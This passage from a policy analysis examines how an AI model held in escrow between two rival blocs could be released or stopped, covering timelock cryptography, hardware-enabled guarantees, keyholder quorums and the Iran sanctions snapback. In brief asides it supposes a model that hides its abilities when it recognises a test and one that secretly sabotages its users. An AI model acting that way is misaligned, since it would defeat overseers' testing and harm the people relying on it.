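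The current version of the network signs a round every three seconds, so Bloc A would choose a round about 31.6 million ahead. Because anyone can read the network's signatures, Bloc A would first encrypt the key so that only Bloc B could read it, then lock the result with tlock. The nodes would not need to know that the message existed.

Gailly and colleagues describe a network of 23 nodes, any 13 of which can produce a signature. If 13 colluded, they could calculate every future signature at once and secretly give Bloc B the one it needed. If 11 refused to sign, nobody could open anything. They could cancel Bloc A's release by refusing to sign for just one round, but this would also block every other message locked to that round and disrupt anyone relying on the network for random numbers then. A private network run for the two blocs would have no other users, so its keyholders could stop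 a release with much less disruption.

The League of Entropy, which runs the nodes, has already voted for a shutdown that made some messages permanently unreadable. In March 2023 it launched a network called fastnet, which supported tlock. A few months later a user found that fastnet's signatures did not quite follow a technical standard. This was not a security flaw, but running fastnet alongside a corrected network would have increased the load on the nodes by 90%. Romailler (2023) explained in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that the League had voted to switch fastnet off in December and delete the key shares, which would make any message locked to a later date impossible to decrypt. The League could not contact users individually because it did not know who they were.

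If Bloc A had used fastnet in March 2023 to lock an escrow for release three years later, the release would have failed even though nobody had objected to it. Bloc A could have locked the key again on the new network, but it might have preferred not to.

The replacement, quicknet, has existed for little longer than the invented escrow would last. drand (2023) announced its general availability in October 2023. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, it started with 22 nodes run by 18 organisations, and members would delete their keys if this network closed too. The League of Entropy's grant plan for maintaining the service runs quarter by quarter to the end of 2026, but Bloc B would need somebody to keep paying for it until 2030. The method is also vulnerable to quantum computers, which could open every locked message early.

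Bloc A could offer a time-lock puzzle as a backup, designed to take longer than three years to solve. If the nodes refused to sign or disappeared, Bloc B would still get the model eventually, so a stop would only delay the release. But the LCS35 time-lock puzzle was solved years earlier than its designer expected, so Bloc A would have reason to fear that the backup would open before the scheduled release.

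### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. It could pay Bloc B compensation on a fixed date without anyone's consent, because the blockchain records who owns the money. But it can't keep a decryption key secret until a release date, because every computer that runs a public contract can read its contents. If Bloc A put the key in the contract, everyone could read it in 2027.

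Gailly and colleagues suggest dividing the work between the contract and a network of keyholders. The contract would state the condition, such as "the date is 1 January 2030 and the model has passed the test", and confirm when it was true. The keyholders would then sign that exact statement, and their signature would unlock the model. They could still sign too early or refuse to sign, as in the drand network.

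The contract adds other people who could interfere. It can check the date by itself, but someone has to report the test result, and a false report could cause or prevent the release. Many contracts also allow somebody to change the code, for instance to repair the kinds of faults that have caused large losses. The release could therefore be cancelled in any of three ways: enough keyholders refuse, someone reports a false result, or someone changes the contract. Making the contract unchangeable would prevent only the third.

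Cryptographers have looked for a way to remove the keyholders. With *witness encryption*, anyone who can prove a given mathematical statement can decrypt a message. Jager (2015) combined this with Bitcoin, whose computers add new blocks to a public record at a fairly steady rate. The growing record would serve as both the clock and the proof that enough time had passed. But Gailly and colleagues note that a later scheme of this type depends on mathematical tools that nobody has yet built securely.

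### Chips with their own clock

A sealed chip could keep the key secret and release it when its internal clock reached the right date. A flexHEG module might do this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for such a module. If the chip were in Bloc B's building, it could release the key without a message from Bloc A or anyone else.

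The clock would be an obvious target, because Bloc B would gain by making it run fast. It would also need power for three years. If the battery failed, the chip would have no record of how long it had been off, and its designers would have to decide in advance whether it should release the key, wait longer or erase everything. The chip could check the date against signed messages from outside, but then whoever signed them could stop the release by not sending them. Using drand's signatures as the clock would bring back the dependence on its nodes.

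The release also depends on the chip's built-in software, or firmware. Petrie and Aarne explain that many devices will run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. This keeps out intruders, but whoever holds the signing key could write a version that releases the decryption key immediately or never. Petrie and Aarne even suggest that a firmware update might add operating licences to existing AI chips. For the new module, they want updates to need approval from several parties named in advance.

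The chip's location determines which of these threats matters more. If the chip were in Bloc B's building, Bloc A could not force anyone to install an update that blocked the release, but Bloc B might steal the signing key and install an update that triggered the release early. If the chip were at a site Bloc A controlled, the main danger would be that Bloc A cancelled the release. It could do this simply by breaking the seal, which would make the module erase its secrets. Bloc B could guard against damage to a single chip by requiring that the key be split among several chips in different places.

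Petrie and Aarne aimed for a design that manufacturers could deploy by 2027. They estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for new AI chips containing the module to replace older ones in frontier development. An escrow would need only a few chips, so it would not have to wait for this replacement, but they allowed one to four years just to add the module to the leading chip designs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that chips could not easily enforce the continuous sharing of new models without a trusted third party. One likely reason is that delivery is hard to prove. Bloc A's chips can confirm that they sent a file, but not that Bloc B received it. If the chips require a receipt before they run Bloc A's new model, Bloc B can keep the model switched off by refusing to send one. If they don't, Bloc A can cut the cable and claim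 to have shared the model. A third party could accept the file and issue the receipt, but both blocs would then depend on that party.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew its operating licences. They don't expect states to do this regularly, but think it would give a lagging state leverage to demand access to technology. In the invented case, if Bloc A blocked a release, Bloc B could refuse to renew the licences for Bloc A's chips. Bloc B still would not have the model, but Bloc A would lose much of its AI computing power.

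### Cancelling with the recipient's help

Suppose Bloc B's scientists confirm the December 2029 warning, and Bloc A offers a safer model in exchange for giving up the old one. Bloc B might accept. But if a puzzle or a public network protects the key, Bloc B could take the new model, secretly keep the old model's encrypted files, and open them in January. Bloc B cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

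Unruh, in *Revocable Quantum Timed-Release Encryption* (2014), found a theoretical solution. He compares it to a locked box with a timer. If the recipient returns the box unopened before the timer runs out, the sender knows that the recipient has not read the message inside. Quantum information can provide the same assurance because an unknown quantum state generally can't be copied, whereas a recipient could copy ordinary data before returning it.

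A quantum bit, such as a single particle of light, can store a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called bases. Reading it in the correct basis gives the right value, while reading it in the wrong one gives a random value and disturbs what was there. Unruh's basic scheme has four steps:

1. The sender stores each bit of the message in a randomly chosen basis.
2. The sender puts the list of bases in an ordinary time-lock and gives the recipient both the quantum bits and the locked list.
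3. A recipient who waits until the release date can open the list and read the message.
4. A recipient who wants to give up the message returns the quantum bits before that date. The sender measures them in the correct bases and checks that they still hold the right values.

If they do, the recipient has almost certainly not kept a copy of the whole message. A recipient who guessed a few bases correctly might still learn a few bits, so Unruh also gives more complicated versions that protect the entire message. In some of his schemes, the recipient could not recover the message after a successful return, even with unlimited computing power.

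This would let the two blocs agree to cancel the release in a way that Bloc A could check. Bloc A still could not cancel it alone, because Bloc B could keep the quantum bits. Only the decryption key would need to be handled this way.

In practice, Bloc B would have to store the quantum bits reliably for three years. Unruh thought that storage for seconds or minutes might soon be possible, but that longer storage was far beyond the technology of the time. A quantum computer could also break the repeated-squaring puzzle used for the time-lock, so Unruh proposed one in which the solver applies a scrambling function over and over. Creating that puzzle takes as long as solving it, so Bloc A would have had to start computing in January 2024 to have a three-year lock ready for January 2027.

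Later researchers removed the need to send anything quantum back. Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) describes a scheme in which the recipient can delete the encrypted message and prove it with an ordinary string of bits. The sender can then be confident that the recipient will never read the message, even if the decryption key later becomes public. In an escrow, once Bloc B had proved deletion, it would be unable to use the drand nodes' signature even if they published it on schedule.

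Hiroka, Morimae, Nishimaki and Yamakawa extended this to public-key encryption in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021), so the two sides no longer need to share a secret key beforehand. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) showed how to add certified deletion to any public-key encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets the sender upload the message with ordinary equipment. The recipient still needs a quantum computer and has to preserve the quantum data until it deletes or reads the message.

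### Who could still intervene

The table compares the mechanisms for the escrow between Bloc A and Bloc B. It assumes that Bloc B already has the encrypted weights.

| Mechanism | Who can stop it | Who can hasten it | How certain the date is | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | Nobody, unless they destroy every copy | Anyone with faster hardware, the secret primes or a quantum computer | Could be wrong by years | Usable now, but best for delays under a month |
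| Five custodians, three shares needed | Any three custodians, or a government that can pressure them | Any three custodians | Exact, if three custodians obey | Usable now |
| Public network of 23 nodes, 13 needed | Any 11 nodes, or a vote to shut down | Any 13 nodes, or anyone with a quantum computer | Within seconds, if the network survives | In public use, with little record of locks lasting three years |
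| Smart contract with keyholders | Enough keyholders, or anyone able to change the contract or falsify a report | A quorum of keyholders, or anyone able to trigger the condition falsely | Exact for a date, less so for an event or test | The parts exist, but a version without keyholders does not |
| Sealed chips with a clock | Whoever can reach the chips, and whoever signs the time if it comes from outside | Anyone able to fool the clock, break the seal undetected or sign new firmware | Good, if the clock keeps power and time | In development |
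| Revocable quantum encryption | Bloc B, by proving that it has given up the key, and anyone able to stop the time-lock it uses | Anyone able to open that time-lock early | The same as for that time-lock | Theoretical, because it needs quantum storage for years |

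## Choosing who may stop a release

Most release mechanisms let someone stop the handover, even if only by doing nothing. Bloc A and Bloc B would do better to choose in 2027 who may use an override than to leave that power to whoever happens to hold the key.

### Six candidates

An ideal candidate for the power to stop a release would understand the danger, gain nothing from delay, and suffer if a dangerous model were released. None of the obvious candidates meets all three requirements.

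| Candidate | What it knows | Interest in delay | Exposure to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A, the depositor | The most, because it uses the model every day | Strong, because delay preserves its lead | High, especially if Bloc B turns the model against it |
| Bloc B, the beneficiary | Little, unless it can test the model before release | None, unless Bloc A offers something better | High for an accident, lower for a weapon it controls |
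| The custodian | How to guard the key, but little about the model | Small, though its host government may have one | The same as any bystander's |
| A panel of experts | How to test a model, if it has access | Small, but members may fear blame for a disaster | The same as any bystander's |
| A court | The agreement and the law, but little about AI | Small, though its procedures may be slow | The same as any bystander's |
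| A group of outside states | What their own agencies find and what the blocs tell them | Mixed, depending on their alliances | High, with no model in return |

Bloc A has the best evidence but also the worst motive. It should be able to raise the alarm and present its findings, but somebody else should decide whether to stop the release.

Bloc B never gains from a false stop, so requiring its consent for any stop would protect it from one. Such a rule might even work for some dangers. If Bloc B's scientists found that the model tended to sabotage its users' work, Bloc B would be the first victim and would probably agree to a stop. But Bloc B might want the model even more if its scientists found that the model could disable another country's power grid.

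The parties would choose a custodian for its ability to keep a secret, which does not qualify it to judge an AI model. Letting it decide when to stop a release would give both blocs another reason to bribe or threaten it. It is safer for the custodian to obey stop orders only when a quorum of separate keyholders has signed them.

Experts could judge the evidence better, but even honest experts may lean towards stopping a release, because they would face worse consequences for wrongly allowing one than for wrongly stopping one. Everyone will know if a model they release helps cause a pandemic, but nobody may ever find out that a model they stopped was safe.

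A court is better suited to decide whether the keyholders followed the agreed procedure than to decide whether a model can help make a biological weapon. It may also be too slow to act on a warning that arrives a month before the release.

Outside states could represent people who never agreed to the bargain but would be harmed by a dangerous model. But these states would also have their own interests. An ally of Bloc A might favour delay, while a country hoping for a similar deal might want this release to go ahead.

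*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much smaller group. Its executive council would start with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes. A two-member council may suit a halt to AI development that both countries want to maintain. In an escrow, the two members would probably disagree about the December 2029 report. Bloc B could block a stop that needed both signatures, and Bloc A could block a release that needed both. Outside keyholders could break the deadlock.

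### How many keyholders should have to agree

Suppose that five outsiders hold the override. Each has a 0.8 chance of voting to stop a dangerous model and a 0.2 chance of voting to stop a safe one, and each votes independently of the others. If a stop needs three votes, the chance that they stop a dangerous model is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keyholders vote to stop. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.06, the chance that they stop a safe model. The table shows the results for every possible quorum, first for five independent keyholders and then for a group in which two members always vote to stop.

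| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped, with two biased members | Safe models stopped, with two biased members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 99% | 49% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 51% | 0.8% |

Suppose five keyholders each judge correctly four times in five whether a model is safe. If any one of them could stop a release alone, the group would block about two in three safe models. If stopping a release required all five to agree, the group would miss about two in three dangerous models.

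The choice between three and four votes depends on the chance of danger and the size of the harm. With a 5% chance of danger, a harm 20 times the benefit *B*, and permanent stops, the override is worth 0.84*B* with a quorum of three and 0.69*B* with a quorum of four. If the chance of danger is only 1% and the harm only 5*B*, a quorum of three does slightly more harm than good, while a quorum of four is worth about 0.02*B*.

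Even an impartial group would often be wrong when it stopped a release, because most models would be safe. If each model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, just over half of the stops by a quorum of three would block a safe model. With a quorum of four, about 15% would. So Bloc B could reasonably doubt a stop even if it trusted every keyholder.

Biased keyholders make false stops much more likely. Suppose Bloc A appoints two keyholders who will always vote to stop. A quorum of three then needs only one more vote, and the false-stop rate rises from 6% to 49%, slightly above the level at which Bloc B would refuse to sign in the earlier illustration. Raising the quorum to four reduces the rate to 10% and still stops 90% of dangerous models.

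A higher quorum has the opposite effect if the biased members favour Bloc B. If two keyholders never vote to stop, a quorum of three stops only 51% of dangerous models, and a quorum of four can never be reached. The parties therefore need to know which bloc the biased members are likely to favour before they choose a quorum. If they cannot keep partisans out, they could let each bloc appoint one member. With one member who always votes to stop, one who never does and three independents, a quorum of three stops 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

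Better judgement by the keyholders would help more than any of these adjustments. If each of five independent keyholders were right nine times in ten, a quorum of three would stop 99% of dangerous models and less than 1% of safe ones. This is a reason to choose keyholders who can test the model themselves, and to give them access well before the release date.

### Shared intelligence and alliances

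These figures depend on the keyholders making their mistakes independently. But five governments might all rely on the same report from Bloc A's testers. If they always followed it, they would all vote the same way, whatever the quorum. If the report was right 80% of the time, the group would stop 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

Partial dependence also causes many more safe models to be stopped. Suppose the keyholders follow the shared report in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. A quorum of four would then stop 10% of safe models instead of 0.7%, and a quorum of three would stop 13% instead of 6%. The higher quorum loses most of its advantage because, when the keyholders all follow a mistaken report, they produce enough votes to meet either quorum.

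An alliance can have the same effect without any shared evidence. If three of the five keyholders always vote together, they decide every case under a quorum of three, so the group is again no better than a single member. Under a quorum of four, the allies need one outsider to join them, and the group would stop 77% of dangerous models and 7% of safe ones.

The designers would therefore have to consider who pays the keyholders, who can threaten them and where they get their information, as well as their nationalities. They could give each keyholder a separate laboratory and require a first vote before anyone sees the others' conclusions. They could also allow only evidence that every keyholder can examine, so that Bloc A could not brief its allies in private. This rule would exclude some genuine intelligence, since Bloc A might be unable to reveal how it learned about a danger. A model that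 hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test could still fool all the laboratories.

### Whether silence means release or hold

The agreement has to determine what happens if a keyholder doesn't vote, a case we have not considered so far. The keyholder might be ill, under arrest, afraid to act or unable to find the key.

An absent keyholder has the same effect as one who votes for release if a stop needs three votes, and as one who votes to stop if release needs three. The two rules give identical results when all five keyholders vote, but differ widely when two are absent. If a stop needs three votes, the remaining three keyholders must all vote to stop, so they catch 51% of dangerous models and block 0.8% of safe ones. If release needs three votes, they must all vote for release, so 99% of dangerous models stay locked, but so do 49% of safe ones.

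The rule also affects who would gain from keeping keyholders away from a vote. Bloc B would gain if silence meant release, and Bloc A would gain if silence meant hold. Outsiders would usually prefer hold because a missed danger is harder to repair than a delay. Bloc B would want release because it will already have made its sacrifice by January 2030.

If the decryption key is split among custodians, the model stays locked when too many of them fail to send their shares. To make release the default instead, the custodians would need machines that sent their shares automatically on the release date unless a properly signed stop order arrived first. Those machines could not be in Bloc B's building, because Bloc B could keep the order from reaching them.

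### Chip rules that every approver must sign

The most detailed plan for sharing this kind of power concerns AI chips in general. In an appendix to their study of international security, Aarne and Petrie consider who should be able to change the rules on chips with a flexHEG module. Their basic design has four parts:

- A small set of major states or blocs act as *approvers*. The manufacturer builds their public keys into each module so that it can check their signatures.
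- A change to the rules takes effect only if all approvers sign it.
- Each update expires like an operating licence, for example after three months, and the chip then locks or falls back on its baseline rules.
- If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Unanimity keeps a hostile group from imposing rules on one of its members. But the approver least worried about AI sets the level of caution for everyone, because no new restriction can pass without its signature. Adding approvers slows every decision and makes it more likely that one of them will be very tolerant of risk. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a single approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

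The main alternative is voting, in which a change needs *k* of *n* votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. But a majority could then write a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, because of a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore demand enough votes to block changes alone. That takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie say, because if three of five votes can pass a rule, a state with two votes can still lose to the other three. Aarne and Petrie add that states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they wanted protection against any one country becoming too powerful and did not know which country that would be.

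The expiry dates ensure that everyone installs new rules. If updates were voluntary, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a restriction and then be the only one able to ignore it. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, so that engineers can correct early faults quickly, and longer ones once the software is stable. If AI began to advance much faster, the approvers might have to shorten the lifetimes again.

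But combining expiry with unanimity lets a single approver make demands of the others by threatening not to sign the next update, without which their chips would lock. Aarne and Petrie are most concerned about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while still using its own.

If fewer approvers are needed to extend the rules, a single approver has less power to make demands by refusing, but cheating becomes possible. If one signature were enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could still refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third.

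Two technical measures might help. Chips could prove to outsiders which rules they are running, although a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Each approver's signing key could also be kept in a sealed module that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not issue two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to further research.

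Another option is to accept the veto. Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so perhaps its development should continue only while all the major parties consent. A group able to withhold its signature could also demand stronger safety measures or a fairer share of the benefits. To limit the disruption, the veto might cover only chips used for AI research. Chips that run existing models, including those in critical systems, would fall back on the baseline rules when an update expired.

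A veto is some evidence that a state is sincere about a danger if the state shares in the sacrifice. For example, if Bloc A vetoes all further AI research, it has to stop its own research too. Vetoing the release of escrowed capabilities is much weaker evidence, because Bloc A gives up nothing and keeps the benefit of Bloc B's restraint.

Aarne and Petrie's ratchet lets rules become looser but never stricter, which removes the fear of abusive updates. They imagine governments adopting one after a serious AI accident. New chips would at first run only approved models in dedicated data centres, and governments would permit other large computations one type at a time. After a general pause, research would gradually move to these chips. But better algorithms could make computations below the original size limit dangerous, and nobody could then tighten the rules.

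The two blocs could let the keyholders raise the number of votes needed to stop a release but never lower it. Bloc B would then know that the power to block its model could never grow. But if a danger were discovered in the final month, the override would be at its weakest.

### Changing the keyholders

The ten-minute updates that Dalrymple wants are far too fast for several governments to study the evidence and sign. A release with a date fixed three years ahead rarely needs such speed. Speed matters more if Bloc B is running the model on sealed chips under rules that others can still change. In that case, a small group could have the power to order a brief pause, as the security councils of some blockchains do, while the full set of keyholders decides what to do.

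He also wants the system to have a "quorum to change the quorum". One or a few governments could set up the rules and later bring in more countries without replacing the chips. An escrow needs something similar because keyholders may resign, die, lose their keys or change sides within three years.

Whoever can change the membership can also control later votes. If any three of five keyholders can replace the other two, three allies could remove their opponents in 2028 and have a unanimous group ready to stop the release in 2030. They could also reduce the quorum to one and give the remaining key to Bloc A. A change of membership should therefore need more votes than a stop, as well as the consent of both blocs. Requiring four of the five votes would still let the group replace one keyholder who had lost a key, which would be impossible if all five had to vote.

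Dalrymple's permanent limits on future rules could protect the most important terms. For example, the blocs could agree at the start that the quorum would never fall below three, and the machinery would reject any later change that set it lower. Dalrymple also requires that owners can see every policy that might restrict their chips, with no hidden way to shut them down. In an escrow, this would mean giving Bloc B a complete list of the keys that could stop the release.

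### How the Iran snapback lets one state act

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Any one of the other governments in the deal could start the "snapback" procedure to bring the sanctions back, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025. Iran's position was much like Bloc B's.

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Either China or Russia could therefore have protected Iran from new sanctions. The full text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) shows how the drafters avoided this problem:

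1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of something it believes to be "significant non-performance" of another party's commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

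Because the vote is on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, any one permanent member can restore the sanctions with a veto. To keep the relief, Iran's supporters need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Under the same resolution, the Council's silence had the opposite effect on trade in nuclear equipment. If a joint commission of the deal's members recommended a transaction, it was approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A single permanent member could protect the transaction by vetoing the rejection. The drafters were willing to let doubtful cases go ahead when the commission had already examined them, but not when one of the parties alleged a serious breach.

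The deal gave Iran and its trading partners some protections. The state that gave notice could cancel the process by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the issue. The returning sanctions would not apply to contracts signed earlier, provided those contracts were consistent with the deal. Iran also stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so using the snapback risked ending the whole deal.

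France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) each invoked the snapback "individually in our national capacity" in their notice, *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025). One notice would have been enough, but with separate ones, the others could still stand if somebody successfully challenged one government's right to act.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom later set out their reasons in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025). They wrote that Iran had exceeded all the limits on its nuclear programme since 2019, that they had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, and that in July 2025 they had offered to extend the snapback deadline to allow more talks. Iran did not accept the offer, which, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, required it to resume cooperation with nuclear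 inspectors, address concerns about its uranium stockpile and return to serious negotiations.

On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution had too few votes to pass, so no member needed to veto it. China and Russia then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that this proposal failed by the same margin on 26 September.

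The E3 had waited six years after Iran began exceeding the limits, then acted 51 days before their power to restore sanctions would have expired. The British representative warned that continuing sanctions relief would permanently end six earlier resolutions on Iran. Keyholders in an escrow would face a similar deadline in December 2029. If they were unsure about the model, they might stop the release simply because they would have no later chance. Extending the deadline would give them more time to investigate, but Bloc B, like Iran, might refuse because it could not be sure that the extension would be the last.

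### When the parties dispute the stop itself

China, Iran and Russia never accepted that the E3 had triggered the snapback. Security Council Report (2025) summarises the objections they made in a letter of 2 September. They argued that the notice was "null and void" because the E3 had sided with the United States after it left the deal, kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and failed to complete the deal's dispute procedure. Russia told the Council in September that there had been no snapback. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) wrote on behalf of the three governments that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule, along with the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

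The E3 replied in November that they had followed the procedure "to the letter", and that the return of sanctions had cancelled the October expiry. The resolution's text gives them considerable support. It requires only that a participating state believe there has been a serious breach. It encourages the parties to use the deal's dispute procedure, but does not require them to do so before giving notice, or require the complaining state to have kept its own commitments. China, Iran and Russia can still argue that a state should not enforce a bargain it has broken, and the resolution names no court to settle the question.

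The UN Secretariat treated the snapback as valid, notifying all member states and putting the list of sanctioned people and organisations back online. But the permanent members still disagreed in June 2026 about whether the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The committee that oversees the sanctions could not work normally, and Liberia proposed that the Secretariat provide temporary reports instead. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported that Russia and China were still resisting the committee's reactivation in September.

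The snapback was also supposed to restore an independent panel of experts to report violations. But the Council can appoint the panel only by consensus, so it went without one for a year, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the Secretary-General had proposed members but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. Two weeks later the United States was seeking a separate international body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud (2026) in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. A veto could therefore make the sanctions harder to enforce, even though it could not prevent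 their return.

A stop in an AI escrow would need less cooperation afterwards than sanctions do. If the custodians keep their key shares, Bloc B does not get the model, and nobody has to police the bloc's trade. The greater risk is that the custodians disagree about whether the stop is valid. A few countries that ignore sanctions only weaken them, but if three of five custodians decided that a stop was void and handed over their shares, Bloc B would have the whole model permanently.

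The agreement should therefore name one body to decide whether a stop is valid, and require all the custodians to follow its ruling. A small court would suit this task because the judges would need to examine signatures, deadlines and the terms of the agreement, not the model. The blocs would have to appoint the judges and their substitutes before the deposit, so that neither bloc could later leave the seats empty. The blocs would also have to settle whether a party that has broken the agreement can still call for a stop. The key should stay locked while the court considers a case, because the judges could still order a release afterwards but could not undo one that had already happened.

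## Limiting the grounds, length and cost of a stop

Judges can rule on whether a stop is valid only if the agreement defines a valid one. If it simply allows three keyholders to stop an unsafe release, the judges can check little more than the number of signatures. The table lists seven limits that would keep the override from becoming a general veto. Each could also hinder a justified stop.

| Limit | Abuse it makes harder | Possible cost when the danger is real |
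|---|---|---|
| Listed grounds | Stopping the release for economic or political reasons | Nobody can act on a danger missing from the list |
| A standard of proof | Stopping on a rumour | Early warnings often rest on weak evidence |
| Disclosure of evidence | Inventing or exaggerating a finding | The evidence may itself explain how to do harm |
| Automatic expiry | Delaying until the model is worthless | The release goes ahead if the investigation runs late |
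| A higher quorum for each renewal | Repeating short stops indefinitely | One or two keyholders can end a justified stop |
| Compensation or substitute access | Delaying for profit | The depositor may keep quiet to save money |
| Later review | Lying without consequences | Keyholders may hesitate for fear of blame |

### Grounds and evidence

The American order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 had almost none of these limits. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that no systematic evaluation preceded the order, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, faced no such order. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-bound, reversible where possible and as transparent as is practical. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary,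 who could then suspend the model. Sexton points out that the decision would still be open to political influence.

The two blocs could limit stops to evidence that the model gives serious help with biological or chemical weapons, can disable essential services, or secretly works against its users. A list like this also protects Bloc A's government from lobbying by its own companies, which would profit from another month without a competitor. Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* finds a similar problem in trade agreements, where lobbies can exploit a clause meant for emergencies. This may explain why the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows *safeguards*, temporary limits on imports, only when measurable economic indicators justify them.

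But an override is most useful against unforeseen dangers, which no list can include. The agreement could therefore allow a shorter stop on an unlisted ground if four keyholders agreed instead of three. It could also require evidence that Bloc A did not have when it made the deposit. Otherwise Bloc A could withhold a known flaw for three years and reveal it in the final month.

Ordinary legal standards of proof are poorly suited to deciding whether to stop a release. If the harm from a dangerous model is 20 times the benefit of release, the expected harm exceeds the benefit once the chance of danger is above 5%. A court that stopped a release only if danger was "more likely than not" would release a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, even though the expected harm would be eight times the benefit.

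A standard based only on expected harm would be too lax. Suppose a one-month pause costs 3% of the model's value, and investigators would find half of all real dangers in that time. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds about 0.3%. Bloc A could make that case against almost any frontier model. For a short pause, a better standard would be the quality of the evidence, for example whether two keyholders' laboratories had each reproduced the finding. A cancellation, which does not expire, could require the keyholders to estimate the chance of danger and compare it with an agreed figure.

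Disclosure is hardest for the most serious dangers. If the model has explained how to make a biological weapon, sending Bloc B the full answer would reveal what the stop is meant to withhold. The keyholders' laboratories could repeat the test on the neutral servers and give Bloc B the method and the scores, but withhold the dangerous output. Bloc B would then have to trust the laboratories' interpretation of it.

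### Making every stop expire

If a stop expires after 30 days, Bloc A has to keep persuading the keyholders to renew it, whereas it only has to win one vote if the stop lasts until somebody lifts it. The keyholders can use the 30 days to investigate. The designers can also make each renewal harder to obtain.

The table below shows how often the model is still locked after three votes, one on the first stop and two on renewals. It uses the five keyholders from the earlier illustration, each of whom judges correctly four times in five and considers the evidence afresh at each vote. In the last two columns, two of the keyholders always vote to stop.

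| Votes needed each time | Safe models still locked | Dangerous models still locked | Safe, with two biased members | Dangerous, with two biased members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.02% | 84% | 12% | 98% |
| 3, 4, 4 | Under 0.001% | 51% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 3, 4, 5 | Under 0.001% | 23% | 0.04% | 46% |

A rising quorum protects Bloc B well against biased keyholders, but it can put everyone else in great danger. If the number of votes needed to continue a stop rises to five, a single mistaken member can end it. An impartial group then eventually releases 77% of dangerous models, compared with 16% if the quorum stays at three.

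The rising quorum makes more sense if the investigation produces better evidence. If each keyholder's accuracy improved from 80% to 95% at the first renewal and 99% at the second, the group would still hold 88% of dangerous models after the third vote. The agreement should therefore guarantee the investigators access to the model from the first day. Otherwise Bloc B could obstruct their work and wait for the stop to expire.

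In practice, keyholders would often repeat their earlier votes, so the results would be less extreme than the table shows. Requiring four votes for every renewal might be a reasonable compromise. At the final deadline, Bloc B could get private use on sealed chips, as it might after a middling test result.

Trade safeguards have similar time limits. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, they normally last no more than four years, or eight with an extension, and the importing country must gradually loosen them. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* allows no extension for certain quotas that fall more heavily on particular exporting countries. A stop in an escrow always falls on one beneficiary, so it deserves at least as much suspicion.

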